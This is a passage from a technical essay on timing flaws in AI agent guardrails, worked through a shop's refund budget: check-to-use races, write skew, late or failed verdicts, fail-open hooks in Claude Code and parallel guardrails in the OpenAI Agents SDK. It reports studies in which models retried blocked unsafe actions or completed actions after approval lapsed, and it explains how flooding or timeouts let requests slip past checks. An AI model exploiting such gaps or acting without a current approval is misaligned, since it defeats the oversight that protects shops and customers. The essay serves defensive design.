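| C1, P1, C2, P2 | $100, then $40 | customer 1 | $60 |
| C1, C2, P1, P2 | $100 and $100 | both | $120 |
| C1, C2, P2, P1 | $100 and $100 | both | $120 |
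| C2, C1, P1, P2 | $100 and $100 | both | $120 |
| C2, C1, P2, P1 | $100 and $100 | both | $120 |
| C2, P2, C1, P1 | $100, then $40 | customer 2 | $60 |

Four of the six pay both refunds and overspend by $20. Every check reads the true balance and applies the rule correctly, but the balance changes during the check-use gap, the time between checking an action and carrying it out. Security engineers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. A hook that rewrites a call after a check also makes the verdict stale, but here the call stays the same and the balance changes.

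The share of safe interleavings falls as the number of simultaneous requests grows. Suppose n customers ask for $60 each. Every sequence begins with a check, and the matching payment can fall in any of the 2n − 1 places after it, with equally many interleavings for each place. The sequence is safe only if the payment comes directly after that check, because otherwise another check also reads $100. The safe share is therefore 1/(2n − 1), which is a third for two refunds, a fifth for three and a nineteenth for ten. These are shares of the possible sequences, not probabilities. If payment follows the check within a millisecond, most real runs will be safe, and the fault may go unnoticed for months.

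Reordering the hooks can't close the gap between checking the budget and spending it. A hook that runs before a tool call has to return its verdict before the tool starts, so the gap always remains if the hook only reads the budget.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the race with real model calls. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call used 23. The program checked the budget, waited for the model's answer and only then recorded the usage, so all three sub-agents passed the check before any usage was recorded. Together they used 69 units in each of 30 trials. When the program put a lock around the check and reserved units in advance, they never exceeded the budget in 30 trials. The runs were nearly deterministic, so they show how the race causes overspending but can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Khan also found the same pattern in 11 entries of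 a catalogue of budget problems drawn from public bug reports.

### Checking and paying in one step

An atomic check-and-commit tests the condition and applies the effect as one step that nothing else can interrupt. A database can do this with a single instruction, such as "subtract 60 from the remaining budget if at least 60 is left". For now, this example assumes that sending the money is part of the same step.

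The two refunds can then run in only two orders. Either way the shop spends $60 and has $40 left, so atomicity preserves the limit. But customer 1 gets the money in one order and customer 2 gets it in the other, so the verdict on each refund still depends on the order.

When two refunds of a and b dollars draw on a remaining budget of R, their order matters exactly when each fits the budget alone but the two together exceed it (a ≤ R, b ≤ R and a + b > R). If both fit together, both succeed in either order. A refund larger than R fails in either order and doesn't affect the other. If the amounts are unequal, the order can also change the total refunded. With $100 remaining and requests for $60 and $90, the shop pays out $60 or $90, depending on which request comes first.

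Atomicity achieves what database theory calls serializability here. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) defines a history as the sequence in which the operations of several transactions take place, and a serial history as one in which no transactions overlap. A history is serializable if some serial history of the same transactions produces the same output. Either customer can be the winner, since any serial order will do. The four histories in which both customers are paid are not serializable, because no serial order pays both.

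In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng (2026) adapts the idea to agents and calls it policy-state serializability. Each verdict must match what the policy would return immediately before that action's place in the serial order. If one action finished before another began, it must also come first in that order. So if the shop has paid customer 1 before customer 2 asks, it can't justify a second payment by placing customer 2 first in the order.

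A shop that doesn't want its decisions to depend on which request arrives first needs an extra rule. It could collect requests for a minute and pay the oldest purchases first, or send both refunds to a person whenever it can't approve both. Customers would wait longer, and a request that just missed one batch could still get a different answer in the next.

### Write skew

Putting the check and the payment in one database transaction may not be enough, depending on how strictly the database separates transactions. Under snapshot isolation, a common setting, each transaction reads a fixed copy of the data from the moment it began. The database rejects a transaction only if another one has written to the same item in the meantime.

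*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) illustrates the weakness with a hospital that needs at least one doctor on call. Alice and Bob are both on call when two transactions run at once. Each reads that two doctors are on call, and then one removes Alice and the other removes Bob. The transactions change different rows, so the database accepts both, and nobody is left on call. In this problem, called write skew, two transactions read the same data, write to different places and together break a rule that each would have kept if it had run alone.

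Whether the shop can overspend depends on how it stores the budget. If the remaining budget is a single number that every refund changes, two simultaneous refunds conflict and the database rejects one. If the shop instead records each refund as a new row and adds up the day's rows, the two refunds write different rows, so snapshot isolation accepts both and the shop pays $120.

Current products still have this limit. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a description of a production database, reports that snapshot isolation is the only level it supports and that write skew limits the business rules that transactions can enforce. One workaround is to design the tables so that any two transactions that could together break a rule must write to the same item. The shop would therefore keep the single budget number even if it also keeps a row for each refund. The alternative is a setting that enforces serializability,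 with which the database detects the conflict and makes one transaction start again.

Peng tested what happens when the policy check sits outside the transaction. In one workload, 256 transfers competed for a team budget that could cover 50. When the program read the budget, passed the figure to the Cedar policy engine and then made the transfer, an average of about 81 went through. Cedar evaluated its rule correctly each time, but on an outdated figure. A global lock, a hand-written transaction and Peng's own system, MasuGate, each let through exactly 50.

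Protecting one limit doesn't protect the others. Peng also tested Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit in a simulated purchasing workflow. The toolkit's built-in cost guard checks and charges an agent's daily cost in one atomic step, and no agent exceeded its daily cost limit. But team budgets and stock levels went through ordinary separate checks, and about 13 of the 72 completed workflows per run relied on outdated answers from those checks.

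### The first study of agents' own checks

Even without a guardrail, an agent can create a gap between check and use by reading something in one tool call and relying on it in a later one. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study devoted to this problem in AI agents. Lilienthal and Hong took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with banking, travel, Slack and office environments, and removed those about prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls. They judged that 56 of the remaining 66 tasks contained a step that an outside change could invalidate.

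They tried three defences:

- Prompt rewriting rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring watches for risky pairs of tool calls, which GPT-4o had labelled in advance from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the suite's reference solutions and 14% of those that the agent actually planned.
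- Tool fusing replaces a risky pair with one combined tool, so the model doesn't have to think between the two calls. In the Slack environment, it shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Together, the defences lowered the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8% and shortened the gap by 95%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, too few to establish much. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans that Lilienthal and Hong found by hand. A monitor that catches 14% of 55 plans would flag about eight, so the percentages may count only the races that the monitor detected.

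A gap of 0.07 seconds is still long enough for another program to change a record. Combining two calls into one tool removes the time the model takes to generate the second call, but it doesn't make the pair atomic unless the tool also locks the data or tests the condition as it writes.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two on races between check and use. The survey also describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, as a race of this kind. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog.

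### Harmful and harmless changes

A guard that blocks a call whenever anything has changed is safe but may stop a lot of legitimate work. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* using ShiftGuard, a test system that covers 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting an approved role. For each operation, they paired changes that make the action unsafe with similar changes that leave it safe, then replayed the same proposed action under different guards.

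For example, an agent reads version 17 of a data snapshot that has passed validation, and something changes before the agent promotes it. An epoch guard checks whether anything in the system has changed, using a counter that rises with every change. A version guard checks whether the snapshot's own record has changed, using that record's version number. A predicate guard tests only the conditions that matter, such as whether validation still counts as passed, in the same database instruction that promotes the snapshot.

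| Change before the promotion | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | block | block | block |
| An audit field changes, version becomes 18 | block | block | allow |
| A note goes into a separate telemetry record, version stays 17 | block | allow | allow |

The main experiment ran 3,520 scripted proposals for each guard on a PostgreSQL database and forced every change to land in the gap between check and use. A separate preliminary check, which reads the record, tests it and then writes unconditionally, produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of cases, the same percentage as writing with no check. Five of the 11 test conditions (45.5%) involved a harmful change, so the preliminary check prevented none of the unsafe writes.

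The epoch, version and predicate guards made no unsafe writes under these conditions because each tests and writes in one instruction. Of the 1,600 harmless races, the epoch guard blocked all of them, the version guard 80% and the predicate guard none. Safe completions made up 29.0%, 38.1% and 74.4% of all 3,520 proposals, respectively. These percentages depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose, but the ranking follows from what each guard compares.

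Zheng and colleagues also ran tests in which changes arrived at random times. With 16 other programs making mostly harmful changes and a 0.3-second pause before the agent acted, unchecked writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. With the preliminary check, the unsafe rate never exceeded 0.2% in any of the timed settings, because the check ran after the pause and only a fraction of a millisecond before the write. Checking late therefore helps a lot when changes arrive at random, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who can time the change, or when slow work such as a model call comes between the check and the write.

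A version guard also needs an accurate version number. When the software asked the model to repeat the version it had read, 4.9% of decisions, pooled across three small open models, let an unsafe write through. Suppose the snapshot is at version 17 but the model writes 18. If a failed validation then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. For the Qwen and Gemma models the figure was at most 1.1%. When the software recorded the version itself, the same proposals led to no unsafe writes.

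The predicate guard's weakness is that it tests only the conditions someone has written down. The researchers tried five hazards that the conditions didn't mention:

- Someone had already promoted a newer snapshot.
- The approval for a role had expired.
- Another rotation of the same credential had begun.
- A new job had started using a file that the agent was about to delete.
- The pool had run out of quota for more workers.

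The predicate guard let all five through in every trial. The epoch and version guards stopped the first three because those changes altered the record they monitored, but missed the last two, which altered other tables. A crude guard can therefore catch a hazard its designer forgot, which partly offsets the harm of blocking legitimate work.

Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. For the file deletion, extending the instruction to look for references in the other table caught those that already existed but missed every one that another program was adding at that moment. As in write skew, the two programs were writing to different places. The deletion became safe in all 100 overlapping trials only when both programs had to lock the file's record first, which raised the deletion's median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

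The information in a guard's refusal also affects whether a model retries the unsafe action. The researchers asked four models what to do after a guard blocked a harmful race. The models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given possibly outdated data, but in 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and were given the current value. The guard still has to block the remaining attempts.

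### Approvals withdrawn before the action

Suppose a manager approves an $80 refund and withdraws the approval a minute later, before the agent pays. The order, the amount and the budget have not changed, so a version guard on the order does not block the payment. ShiftGuard included a similar case, in which the software requested authorization from a separate service and then wrote to the database. When the authorization was revoked between those two steps, the write still went ahead.

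Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization as the remedy. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact action. A justification has five parts:

- a live approval
- current values for the facts on which the approval depends
- completion of any steps that had to come first
- a match between the approved action and the one about to run, including its target and content
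- permission to use this route for the action

A single justification has to supply all five. Suppose approval A is still live but covers version 7 of an order, while approval B covers the current version, 8, but the manager has revoked it. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval matching the current version correctly finds both, although nobody currently approves the refund at version 8. A revoked approval does no harm if another complete approval covers the same action.

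Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, checks for a complete justification, and the service that carries out the action repeats the check in the same atomic step as the change. If separate services handle approvals and refunds, one transaction can't cover both, so the approval service issues a single-use reservation with an expiry time, and the refund service uses it up as it makes the payment.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for since-fixed flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code that let an agent do something its approval did not cover. In five, something changed between the approval and the action, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval was too loosely tied to the action. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't represent agent products in general.

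Models can't be relied on to notice the change. One experiment ran each model 36 times, and an approval or a fact behind it changed during every run. The instructions permitted the action only while both held. Without any signal of the change, four of the five models completed an unauthorized action in 25 to 34 runs. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider didn't refuse. The models' tools couldn't reveal some of the changes, so checking more carefully wouldn't have caught them. With a timely notice, the count fell to at most one run for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Gemma 4 still completed an unauthorized action in 10 runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 15.

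LangChain, a widely used agent framework, shows a person the state when the model requests a write, then runs the write once the person approves it, without rechecking the state. In paired tests, it ran all 28 writes that were no longer justified by then, while CommitGate refused all 28. In another test, the models put two approved writes to the same ticket in one message. The first write raised the ticket's version, which invalidated the approval for the second, so CommitGate refused the second. That refusal was correct under a policy that ties approval to the version, but swapping the two writes would have changed which one ran.

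That strictness can make most writes fail when many agents work on one record. When 16 workers tried to change the same ticket at once, exactly one succeeded in each burst on the cloud machines, because its write made the other 15 reservations obsolete. On separate tickets, almost all of them succeeded if the reservations lasted long enough. The added computation averaged less than a millisecond on a path that took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

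A reservation also delays revocation, because if the manager withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the refund can still go through until the reservation expires. A short expiry shortens this delay but makes it more likely that a valid reservation will expire before a slow worker uses it. The guarantee covers only facts that the policy names and actions that pass through the protected service.

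### One approval, several payments

Suppose the manager's approval is in effect, the agent pays the $80, and the payment service's reply gets lost. The agent may conclude that the payment failed and request it again. If the software issues a new single-use token for each request, both tokens are valid and the customer receives $160.

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic replay. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, such as a timeout or a missing reply. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent requested an equivalent action again. The rate was highest after a lost reply, at 58.0%.

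Their system, CapLease, attaches the permission to the user's confirmation instead of the token. It stores a permanent record of the action, the confirmation and the number of permitted uses, and a repeated request retrieves that record instead of creating a new one. Each use then goes through three states:

1. In the issued state, the permission is available.
2. To move it to the prepared state, an agent makes one atomic change that succeeds only if the permission is still issued and nobody has revoked it. If eight agents try at once, at most one succeeds.
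3. The permission becomes committed once the tool returns a receipt.

The prepared state comes with a fixed key that the software sends to the tool. After a crash or a lost reply, the software repeats the call with the same key, and the tool returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests, which included 12,000 forced crashes and restarts. It also resolved every race between revoking a permission and preparing it, because both changes go through the same ledger and one has to come first. If preparation comes first, the revocation is too late. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

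A simpler design that kept the same records on a server and sent the agent only a reference did equally well, so the benefit comes from the permanent record, whatever form the token takes. The tool must also recognise repeated keys, or a payment can still happen twice after a lost reply. The software must also identify requests that mean the same thing in different words. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls that slipped through from 13.9% to 0.9%.

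CapLease would not stop the race over the daily budget, because the two $60 refunds have separate confirmations and each uses its own permission once. The shop still needs an atomic check on the shared total.

### Transactions that span several calls

An agent's work often takes more than one call. It may read an order, plan for several seconds, change the order and then email the customer. A lock on each call doesn't help if another agent changes the order while the first is planning.

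*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats such a group of calls as one transaction. The software records what the agent reads and what it intends to change, then closes the list when the last call finishes. It can make the transaction final only when no earlier work on any of the same resources can still arrive. If something has changed since the agent read it, the software cancels the transaction and the agent tries again.

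Only some actions are easy to cancel, so Atomix groups actions by how far they can be undone. It carries out reversible actions, such as hotel bookings, immediately and undoes them if the transaction fails. It holds back changes it can postpone, such as writes to local files. It also holds back irreversible actions, such as emails, and releases them only when everything else is ready.

In one test, four agents tried to cancel or modify the same orders. With a lock on each call, they broke a consistency rule 4.91 times per run, barely less than the 4.97 without any protection. A lock on the whole workflow prevented this but made agents wait an average of 112 milliseconds, and 45 milliseconds even when they worked on unrelated orders. Checking for changes at the end also prevented it, but some work was rejected. Atomix had no violations or waiting, although a cancelled transaction has to run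 again. In a separate test with 500 emails that should not have been sent, Atomix sent none, while a method that tries to undo actions afterwards sent 400.

Atomix's advantage was small in tests that combined contention, faults and irreversible messages. With a 10% fault rate, 84% of its runs were clean, compared with 82% for checking at the end and 81% for a workflow lock, which is no clear difference. A stronger argument for Atomix is that it avoids the waiting and rejections those methods cause.

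Atomix relies on developers to declare correctly which resources a tool touches and whether its effects are reversible. Tests with deliberately narrow declarations produced 66 violations in 200 cases. Other programs can observe a reversible action before Atomix undoes it. If a transaction sends two emails, the first may go out and the second fail. The prototype also runs in a single process.

Atomix also does not determine whether an action is permitted. When Santos-Grueiro ran it with resource checks alone, six of ten publications went through after their approval had lapsed. Adding CommitGate blocked those six and allowed the four authorized ones to complete.

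### Comparing the methods

The table compares five ways of protecting the shop's daily budget. Each one is safe only if every program that changes the budget goes through it.

| Method | Does the limit hold? | Needless blocking | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all calls one at a time | Yes | None | Every call waits, related or not |
| Lock the budget from check to payment | Yes | None | Calls on the same budget wait |
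| Reserve the amount before paying | Yes, if checking and reserving are one step | Refuses calls when reserved money later goes unspent | Short, even during a long approval |
| Check the version while writing | Yes, if the version covers the whole budget | Refuses calls after harmless changes | Short, but refused calls must start again |
| Check the condition while writing | Yes, for the conditions someone has declared | None on those conditions | Short |

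Version and condition checks can give different results when two $20 refunds draw on a budget with $100 left. A version check refuses the second refund because the first changed the budget record, but a condition check allows it because $80 remains.

Running all calls in sequence is reasonable if each one is quick. With no work between check and payment, Peng's global lock was slightly faster than separate locks for each budget. When each operation took 10 milliseconds, the global lock completed 53 operations a second, compared with 86 for the separate locks.

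When a human must approve a tool call, the gap between check and use may last minutes, which changes how the methods compare. Peng simulated a one-second approval alongside 16 unrelated transfers and one competing for the same budget. Holding the global lock throughout the approval kept it valid but stopped all the unrelated transfers. Releasing the lock and checking again afterwards let those proceed, but the competing transfer used the money and the approved one failed. Reserving the money let all 16 unrelated transfers through, refused the competing one immediately and kept the money for the approved transfer.

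A reservation may hold more than is needed. In Khan's experiment, the locked program reserved 31 units for calls that used only 23, so only one sub-agent could run, although the 60 units would have covered two. If the human approver rejects a reserved refund, the shop may already have refused another customer a refund it could have granted.

Reservations still suit the shop best, because an outside payment company moves the money and no database transaction can include that step. The shop can run its other automatic checks, then test the budget and reserve the $60 in a single instruction, then ask the human approver if necessary. Reserving earlier would tie up money for refunds that the fraud classifier would deny. After the payment, the software confirms the reservation, or releases it if the payment failed. If the payment company's reply gets lost, the software should keep the reservation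 and repeat the request with the same key until it knows whether the customer has been paid.

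## Verdicts that arrive late, fail or compete

A deny-wins rule protects the shop only if the software waits for every verdict before it runs the tool and treats a missing verdict as a denial. If the software pays a refund before the fraud classifier has returned its verdict, a denial comes too late to stop the payment. If the classifier crashes and the software treats the missing verdict as "no objection", the refund can go through even if the classifier would have denied it.

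### A denial that arrives after the payment

Suppose the shop adds a check that reads each customer's message for attempts to trick the agent. To save time, the software starts the check and the agent together. The check takes 3 seconds. The agent's model takes 2 seconds to request an $80 refund, and the payment takes another half a second.

| Time | Agent | Message check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The model starts work | The check starts |
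| 2 s | The model requests the refund and the payment begins | Still running |
| 2.5 s | The payment is complete | Still running |
| 3 s | The software stops the agent | The check returns "deny" |

The check gave the right answer and the software acted on it immediately, but the customer already had the money. On a quiet day the same check might take 0.8 seconds, so the denial would arrive before the model requested the refund and the shop would pay nothing. A developer who tests only on quiet days therefore won't find the fault. If the denial arrives between 2 and 2.5 seconds, the outcome is uncertain, because cancelling the tool may not stop a payment request that has already reached the payment company.

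The shop can still start the check early, as long as the payment waits for the verdict. Let g be the time the check takes, m the time the model takes to request the refund, and p the time the payment takes. An approved refund then takes:

- g + m + p = 5.5 seconds if the agent starts only after the check has finished
- max(g, m) + p = 3.5 seconds if both start together and the payment waits for the check
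- m + p = 2.5 seconds if both start together and the payment doesn't wait

Only the last arrangement can pay a refund that the check later denies, and this can happen whenever the check takes longer than the model (g > m). Making the payment wait for the check adds g − m seconds in that case and no delay otherwise. With the 0.8-second check, both parallel arrangements take 2.5 seconds.

### Parallel guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK

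By default, the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't hold tool calls until its input guardrails finish. These guardrails check the message that starts a run, and a failed check triggers a "tripwire", an error that halts the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents the JavaScript version, warns that the guardrails start alongside the model and its tool calls, so some tools may already have run when a check fails.

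Users noticed this early. In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, rach (2025) proposed a code change that would make the agent wait for the input guardrails to finish. In rach's example, a guardrail is meant to stop an agent from deleting files, but the agent could delete one before the check finished. A maintainer closed the proposal three days later, replying that the behaviour was intended and that developers could run the check in their own code before starting the agent. When rach asked why, the maintainer answered "for latency", since the agent will have made progress by the time the check passes.

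Another user, adeelmc, reported a different problem in version 0.1.0 in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*. The guardrail was triggered and the program received the error, but this did not stop the run, and OpenAI's traces showed tools running afterwards.

In November 2025, OpenAI added a setting called `run_in_parallel` in version 0.6.0 of the Python toolkit. If a developer sets it to false, the guardrail finishes before the agent starts, so no tool can run if the guardrail trips. Two fixes in 2026 made parallel guardrails stop the agent more reliably. Version 0.8.0 began cancelling the model's task when a parallel guardrail trips, and version 0.14.1 stopped further tool execution in streamed runs once the software detects that a guardrail has tripped. Neither fix can undo a tool call that has already finished. Parallel execution is still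 the default in both the JavaScript documentation and its Python counterpart, also titled *Guardrails*, and the Python page gives the same warning about tools.

A blocking input guardrail isn't enough to protect refunds. It reads the customer's message, so it can't check the amount the agent later requests, and it runs only for the first agent in a chain. Output guardrails run after the last agent has finished, when the refund has already been paid. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

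Tool guardrails do this. They run before every call to the tool they protect and can reject the call. They cover only functions the developer has defined, not the toolkit's built-in tools for shell commands, computer control and file patches. For shell commands and file patches, a developer can require human approval instead. The shop could get the 3.5-second arrangement by starting its message check alongside the agent and having a tool guardrail on the refund tool wait for the result.

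### When parallel checking is safe

There is a good case for starting the agent before the check finishes. Most customers are honest, so a check that always runs first delays all of them to stop a few dishonest ones. If the agent and the check start together, the shop wastes work only when the check rejects a request.

Vstorm's *async guardrails* documents another library, whose default mode runs a guard alongside the model and discards the model's result if the guard objects. This is sound as long as nothing irreversible can happen before the verdict. Discarding a draft reply wastes only a little computing time, but if the agent has already made a payment, discarding the record of it doesn't bring the money back.

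Text that a customer has already read can't be taken back either. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum, gui described an agent that streams its output to the user while a guardrail looks for prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack the model. A reply explained that if the guardrail raises an exception, the software cancels every parallel branch still running. No more text appears, but the user keeps whatever has already arrived. Reading data can have lasting effects too. If an agent opens a web address that contains a password, whoever runs the site receives the password.

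OpenAI's default is risky because it runs the check in parallel with the action the check is supposed to stop. Running several checks in parallel with each other is much less risky, provided the software waits for all of them. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for checks that are independent and share no state.

### Competing approvers

In Claude Code, permission-request hooks compete with the host application's own approver, and the first decision applies. Suppose a manager answers through a shop's application while a permission-request hook consults a fraud service. The manager approves an $80 refund after 4 seconds. The fraud service denies it, usually after 1 second but after 6 when busy. The shop therefore pays the refund when the fraud service is busy and refuses it otherwise, although both approvers give the same answers each time. A deny-wins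 rule that waited for both would refuse it every time.

Accepting the first answer is reasonable if the approvers are interchangeable, such as two managers who are each entitled to decide alone. It works badly if they have different information, because the faster one decides even if the slower one knows more. A script will usually answer before a person has finished reading the request. The shop should put its fraud check in a hook that runs before the tool call, where a denial blocks the call before either approver is involved.

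Claude Code ignores some denials from permission-request hooks. A script reports its result to Claude Code with an exit code, and code 2 from a hook that runs before a tool call blocks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, the same code from a permission-request hook has no effect unless the script also returns a formal decision. A hook that asks a model for a verdict can't deny a permission request either. A developer who moves a working check from a pre-call hook to a permission-request hook can therefore lose its denials, leaving the host application to decide alone.

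Claude Code is stricter in sessions that can't show a permission prompt, such as those of some background subagents. It still runs the permission-request hooks and denies the call if none of them returns a decision.

### Hooks that crash or run out of time

Most failed hooks in Claude Code don't block anything by default. If a script or web request reaches its time limit, usually ten minutes, Claude Code cancels it, discards its output and sends the tool call through the normal permission steps. Claude Code may then ask a person, or an allow rule may approve the call automatically. The call also goes through these steps if the script crashes or never starts because a developer mistyped its path. Even exit code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to report a failure, doesn't block the call unless the script also prints a valid denial.

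This default suits hooks that format code or send notifications, since few developers would want a broken formatter to stop all work. It is dangerous for a hook that enforces a refund limit. From version 2.1.295 on, developers can set `onFailure` to "block" on hooks that run a command or send a web request. According to Anthropic, this setting covers commands that can't start, unexpected exit codes, failed web requests, timeouts and invalid output.

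The setting isn't available for hooks that call a tool on an MCP server, an outside program that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol. If the server isn't connected, the refund goes on to the normal permission steps. But if the server sends an answer that Claude Code can't read, Claude Code may refuse the call, depending on the error.

Whether a check that times out or fails blocks the tool call also depends on how the developer installed it. A hook written as a callback function in the developer's own application blocks the call if it times out, while a script with the same logic doesn't. On Windows, a script hook that fails can block the call if the machine has no Git Bash, a Unix-style command shell. Installing Git for Windows can therefore weaken the check, because the same failure no longer blocks the call once Claude Code finds Git Bash. This doesn't happen if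 the developer has set `onFailure` explicitly.

A hook can also give its answer too late. Claude Code stops reading a script's output shortly after the script exits. If the script starts a fraud check in the background and exits before it finishes, a denial printed afterwards has no effect. However, if a script prints "allow" and leaves a background process connected to its output, Claude Code blocks the call. Hooks marked as asynchronous can never block a call, because Claude Code continues without waiting for them.

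Claude Code honours a "defer" verdict only on single, non-interactive calls. For those calls, a missing answer is harmless because the call stays paused with no time limit. When the outside program resumes the session, the hook runs again and can deny the call or defer it again. Approvals in OpenAI's toolkit also keep the call waiting until someone decides. The facts behind other checks may change during a long wait, so the software should repeat those checks before it pays.

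### How load changes a verdict

If the software treats a timeout as "no objection", a verdict can depend on how busy the system is. Suppose the fraud classifier checks refunds one at a time, taking 0.8 seconds for each, and the software stops waiting after 5 seconds. If the agent requests ten refunds at once, the sixth verdict arrives after 4.8 seconds, but the seventh would take 5.6, so the last four refunds go ahead without a fraud check. A fraudulent refund that the classifier would deny in third place would therefore go ahead in eighth place. An attacker could exploit this by placing just six harmless requests ahead of the fraudulent one.

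Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If 1% of checks time out at random, an agent that requests the same forbidden refund 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one request past the classifier. Real timeouts tend to come in bursts when a service is overloaded. This makes them easier to exploit, because an attacker can wait for a burst or cause one.

How missing verdicts are treated matters so much because a deny-wins rule takes the strictest verdict. Counting a missing verdict as "allow" can never make the result stricter, but it can let a timeout turn a denial into a permit. If missing verdicts count as "deny" instead, a timeout can block a legitimate refund but can't cause an unsafe permit.

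Blocking refunds also harms honest customers. In the example with ten requests, the shop would refuse the last four customers whether or not they were honest, and an attacker could stop all refunds by flooding the classifier. OpenAI accepts these drawbacks in its instructions for cybersecurity agents and tells developers to refuse the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The shop could instead treat a missing verdict as "ask". A person could then approve honest refunds during an outage, but might also approve some that the classifier would have denied, especially if hundreds arrived together.

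Whether a hook times out also depends on when its time limit starts. When many model-based hooks are waiting to run, Claude Code starts each hook's time limit only when that hook begins, so time in Claude Code's own queue doesn't count. If a hook sends a request to an outside classifier, time in the classifier's queue does count, so the last four refunds in the example would still time out.

### Comparing the waiting rules

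"First denial wins" can mean two things. The software may hold the call until one check denies it or all of them allow it. It may instead let the call start and try to stop it if a denial arrives. The table treats these as separate rules.

| Waiting rule | Can timing change the verdict? | Effect of a slow check | Effect of a check that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all, missing means deny | Only from allow or ask to deny | Delays every call, up to the time limit | Blocks every call |
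| Wait for all, missing means no objection | Yes, a denial can disappear | Its denial is lost after the time limit | Calls run as if the check didn't exist |
| First answer wins | Yes, whenever approvers disagree | A faster approver decides | Another approver decides |
| First denial wins, call held | Same as waiting for all | Delays approvals, but not denials by other checks | Depends on how the software treats a missing verdict |
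| First denial wins, call not held | The verdict may stay the same but come too late | The tool may finish before the denial | The tool runs unless another check stops it |

The best of these rules for the shop is to hold the call until every check has returned a verdict, but refuse it at the first denial. Like any short-circuiting under deny-wins, this leaves the verdict unchanged and refuses bad calls sooner. It doesn't speed up approvals, because any check that hasn't returned a verdict could still deny the call.

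The shop's hook script should also enforce its own time limit, returning a denial if the fraud classifier hasn't responded within, say, 5 seconds. If the script waits indefinitely, Claude Code eventually cancels it and, by default, sends the refund on to the normal permission steps. The script can't return a denial if it crashes or never starts, so the shop should also set `onFailure` to "block".

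A classifier may still return a verdict after the script has stopped waiting for it. The shop should ignore a late "allow", because it has already refused the refund and the customer or the agent can ask again. If a denial arrives after a payment has gone out, the software should pass the denial to someone who can try to recall the money.

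## Why the same verdict can leave different audit logs

If the software refuses a call at the first denial, the order of pure checks affects the audit log but not the verdict. Suppose the agent requests a $180 refund, which the $100 rule would deny and the fraud classifier would allow. The shop runs its checks one after another, stops at the first denial and logs each check that ran, so the classifier's approval appears in the log only if the classifier runs before the rule.

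| | Rule first | Classifier first |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | $100 rule: deny | Fraud classifier: allow |
| Second entry | None | $100 rule: deny |
| Final verdict | Deny | Deny |

Suppose the shop later learns that the request was fraudulent. The classifier-first log shows an investigator that the classifier missed the fraud and only the refund limit stopped it. The rule-first log contains nothing about the classifier, so the investigator could wrongly assume that both controls worked. The same fraudster could then ask for $90 and get past both.

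Stopping at the first denial can also make a useful check look unnecessary. If the rule and the classifier would both deny a refund, only the one that runs first appears in the log, and a team that counts denials per check may decide to remove the other.

Even when every check runs, a team that counts only the deciding check will undercount how often the others flagged a problem. In one of Besanson's scenarios, with tight budgets, the evidence gate flagged 572 orders and the budget gate flagged 6,531, including 356 that both flagged. The software recorded one deciding gate per order, and the evidence gate was the deciding one for only 445, so a count of deciding gates misses 127 of the 572 orders it flagged.

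### Three levels of agreement

Two logs of the same request can agree at three levels:

1. They end in the same verdict.
2. They also contain the same checks, each with the same individual verdict.
3. They also list their entries in the same sequence.

The rule-first and classifier-first logs have only the verdict in common. If the shop ran every check on every call, both logs would contain the classifier's "allow" and the rule's "deny", and only the order would differ. Sorting the entries by name would make the order match, but then the log wouldn't show which check ran first.

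| Purpose | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Billing for each completed refund | The verdict and the payment |
| Billing for each classifier call | The checks, including repeated ones |
| Incident review | The checks, their verdicts and the order of steps that affected each other |
| Legal evidence | Whatever the claim mentions, such as an approval before a payment |
| Replay | The order of steps that affect each other, and the data they read |

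None of these purposes requires an identical sequence, because swapping two independent checks produces an equivalent trace.

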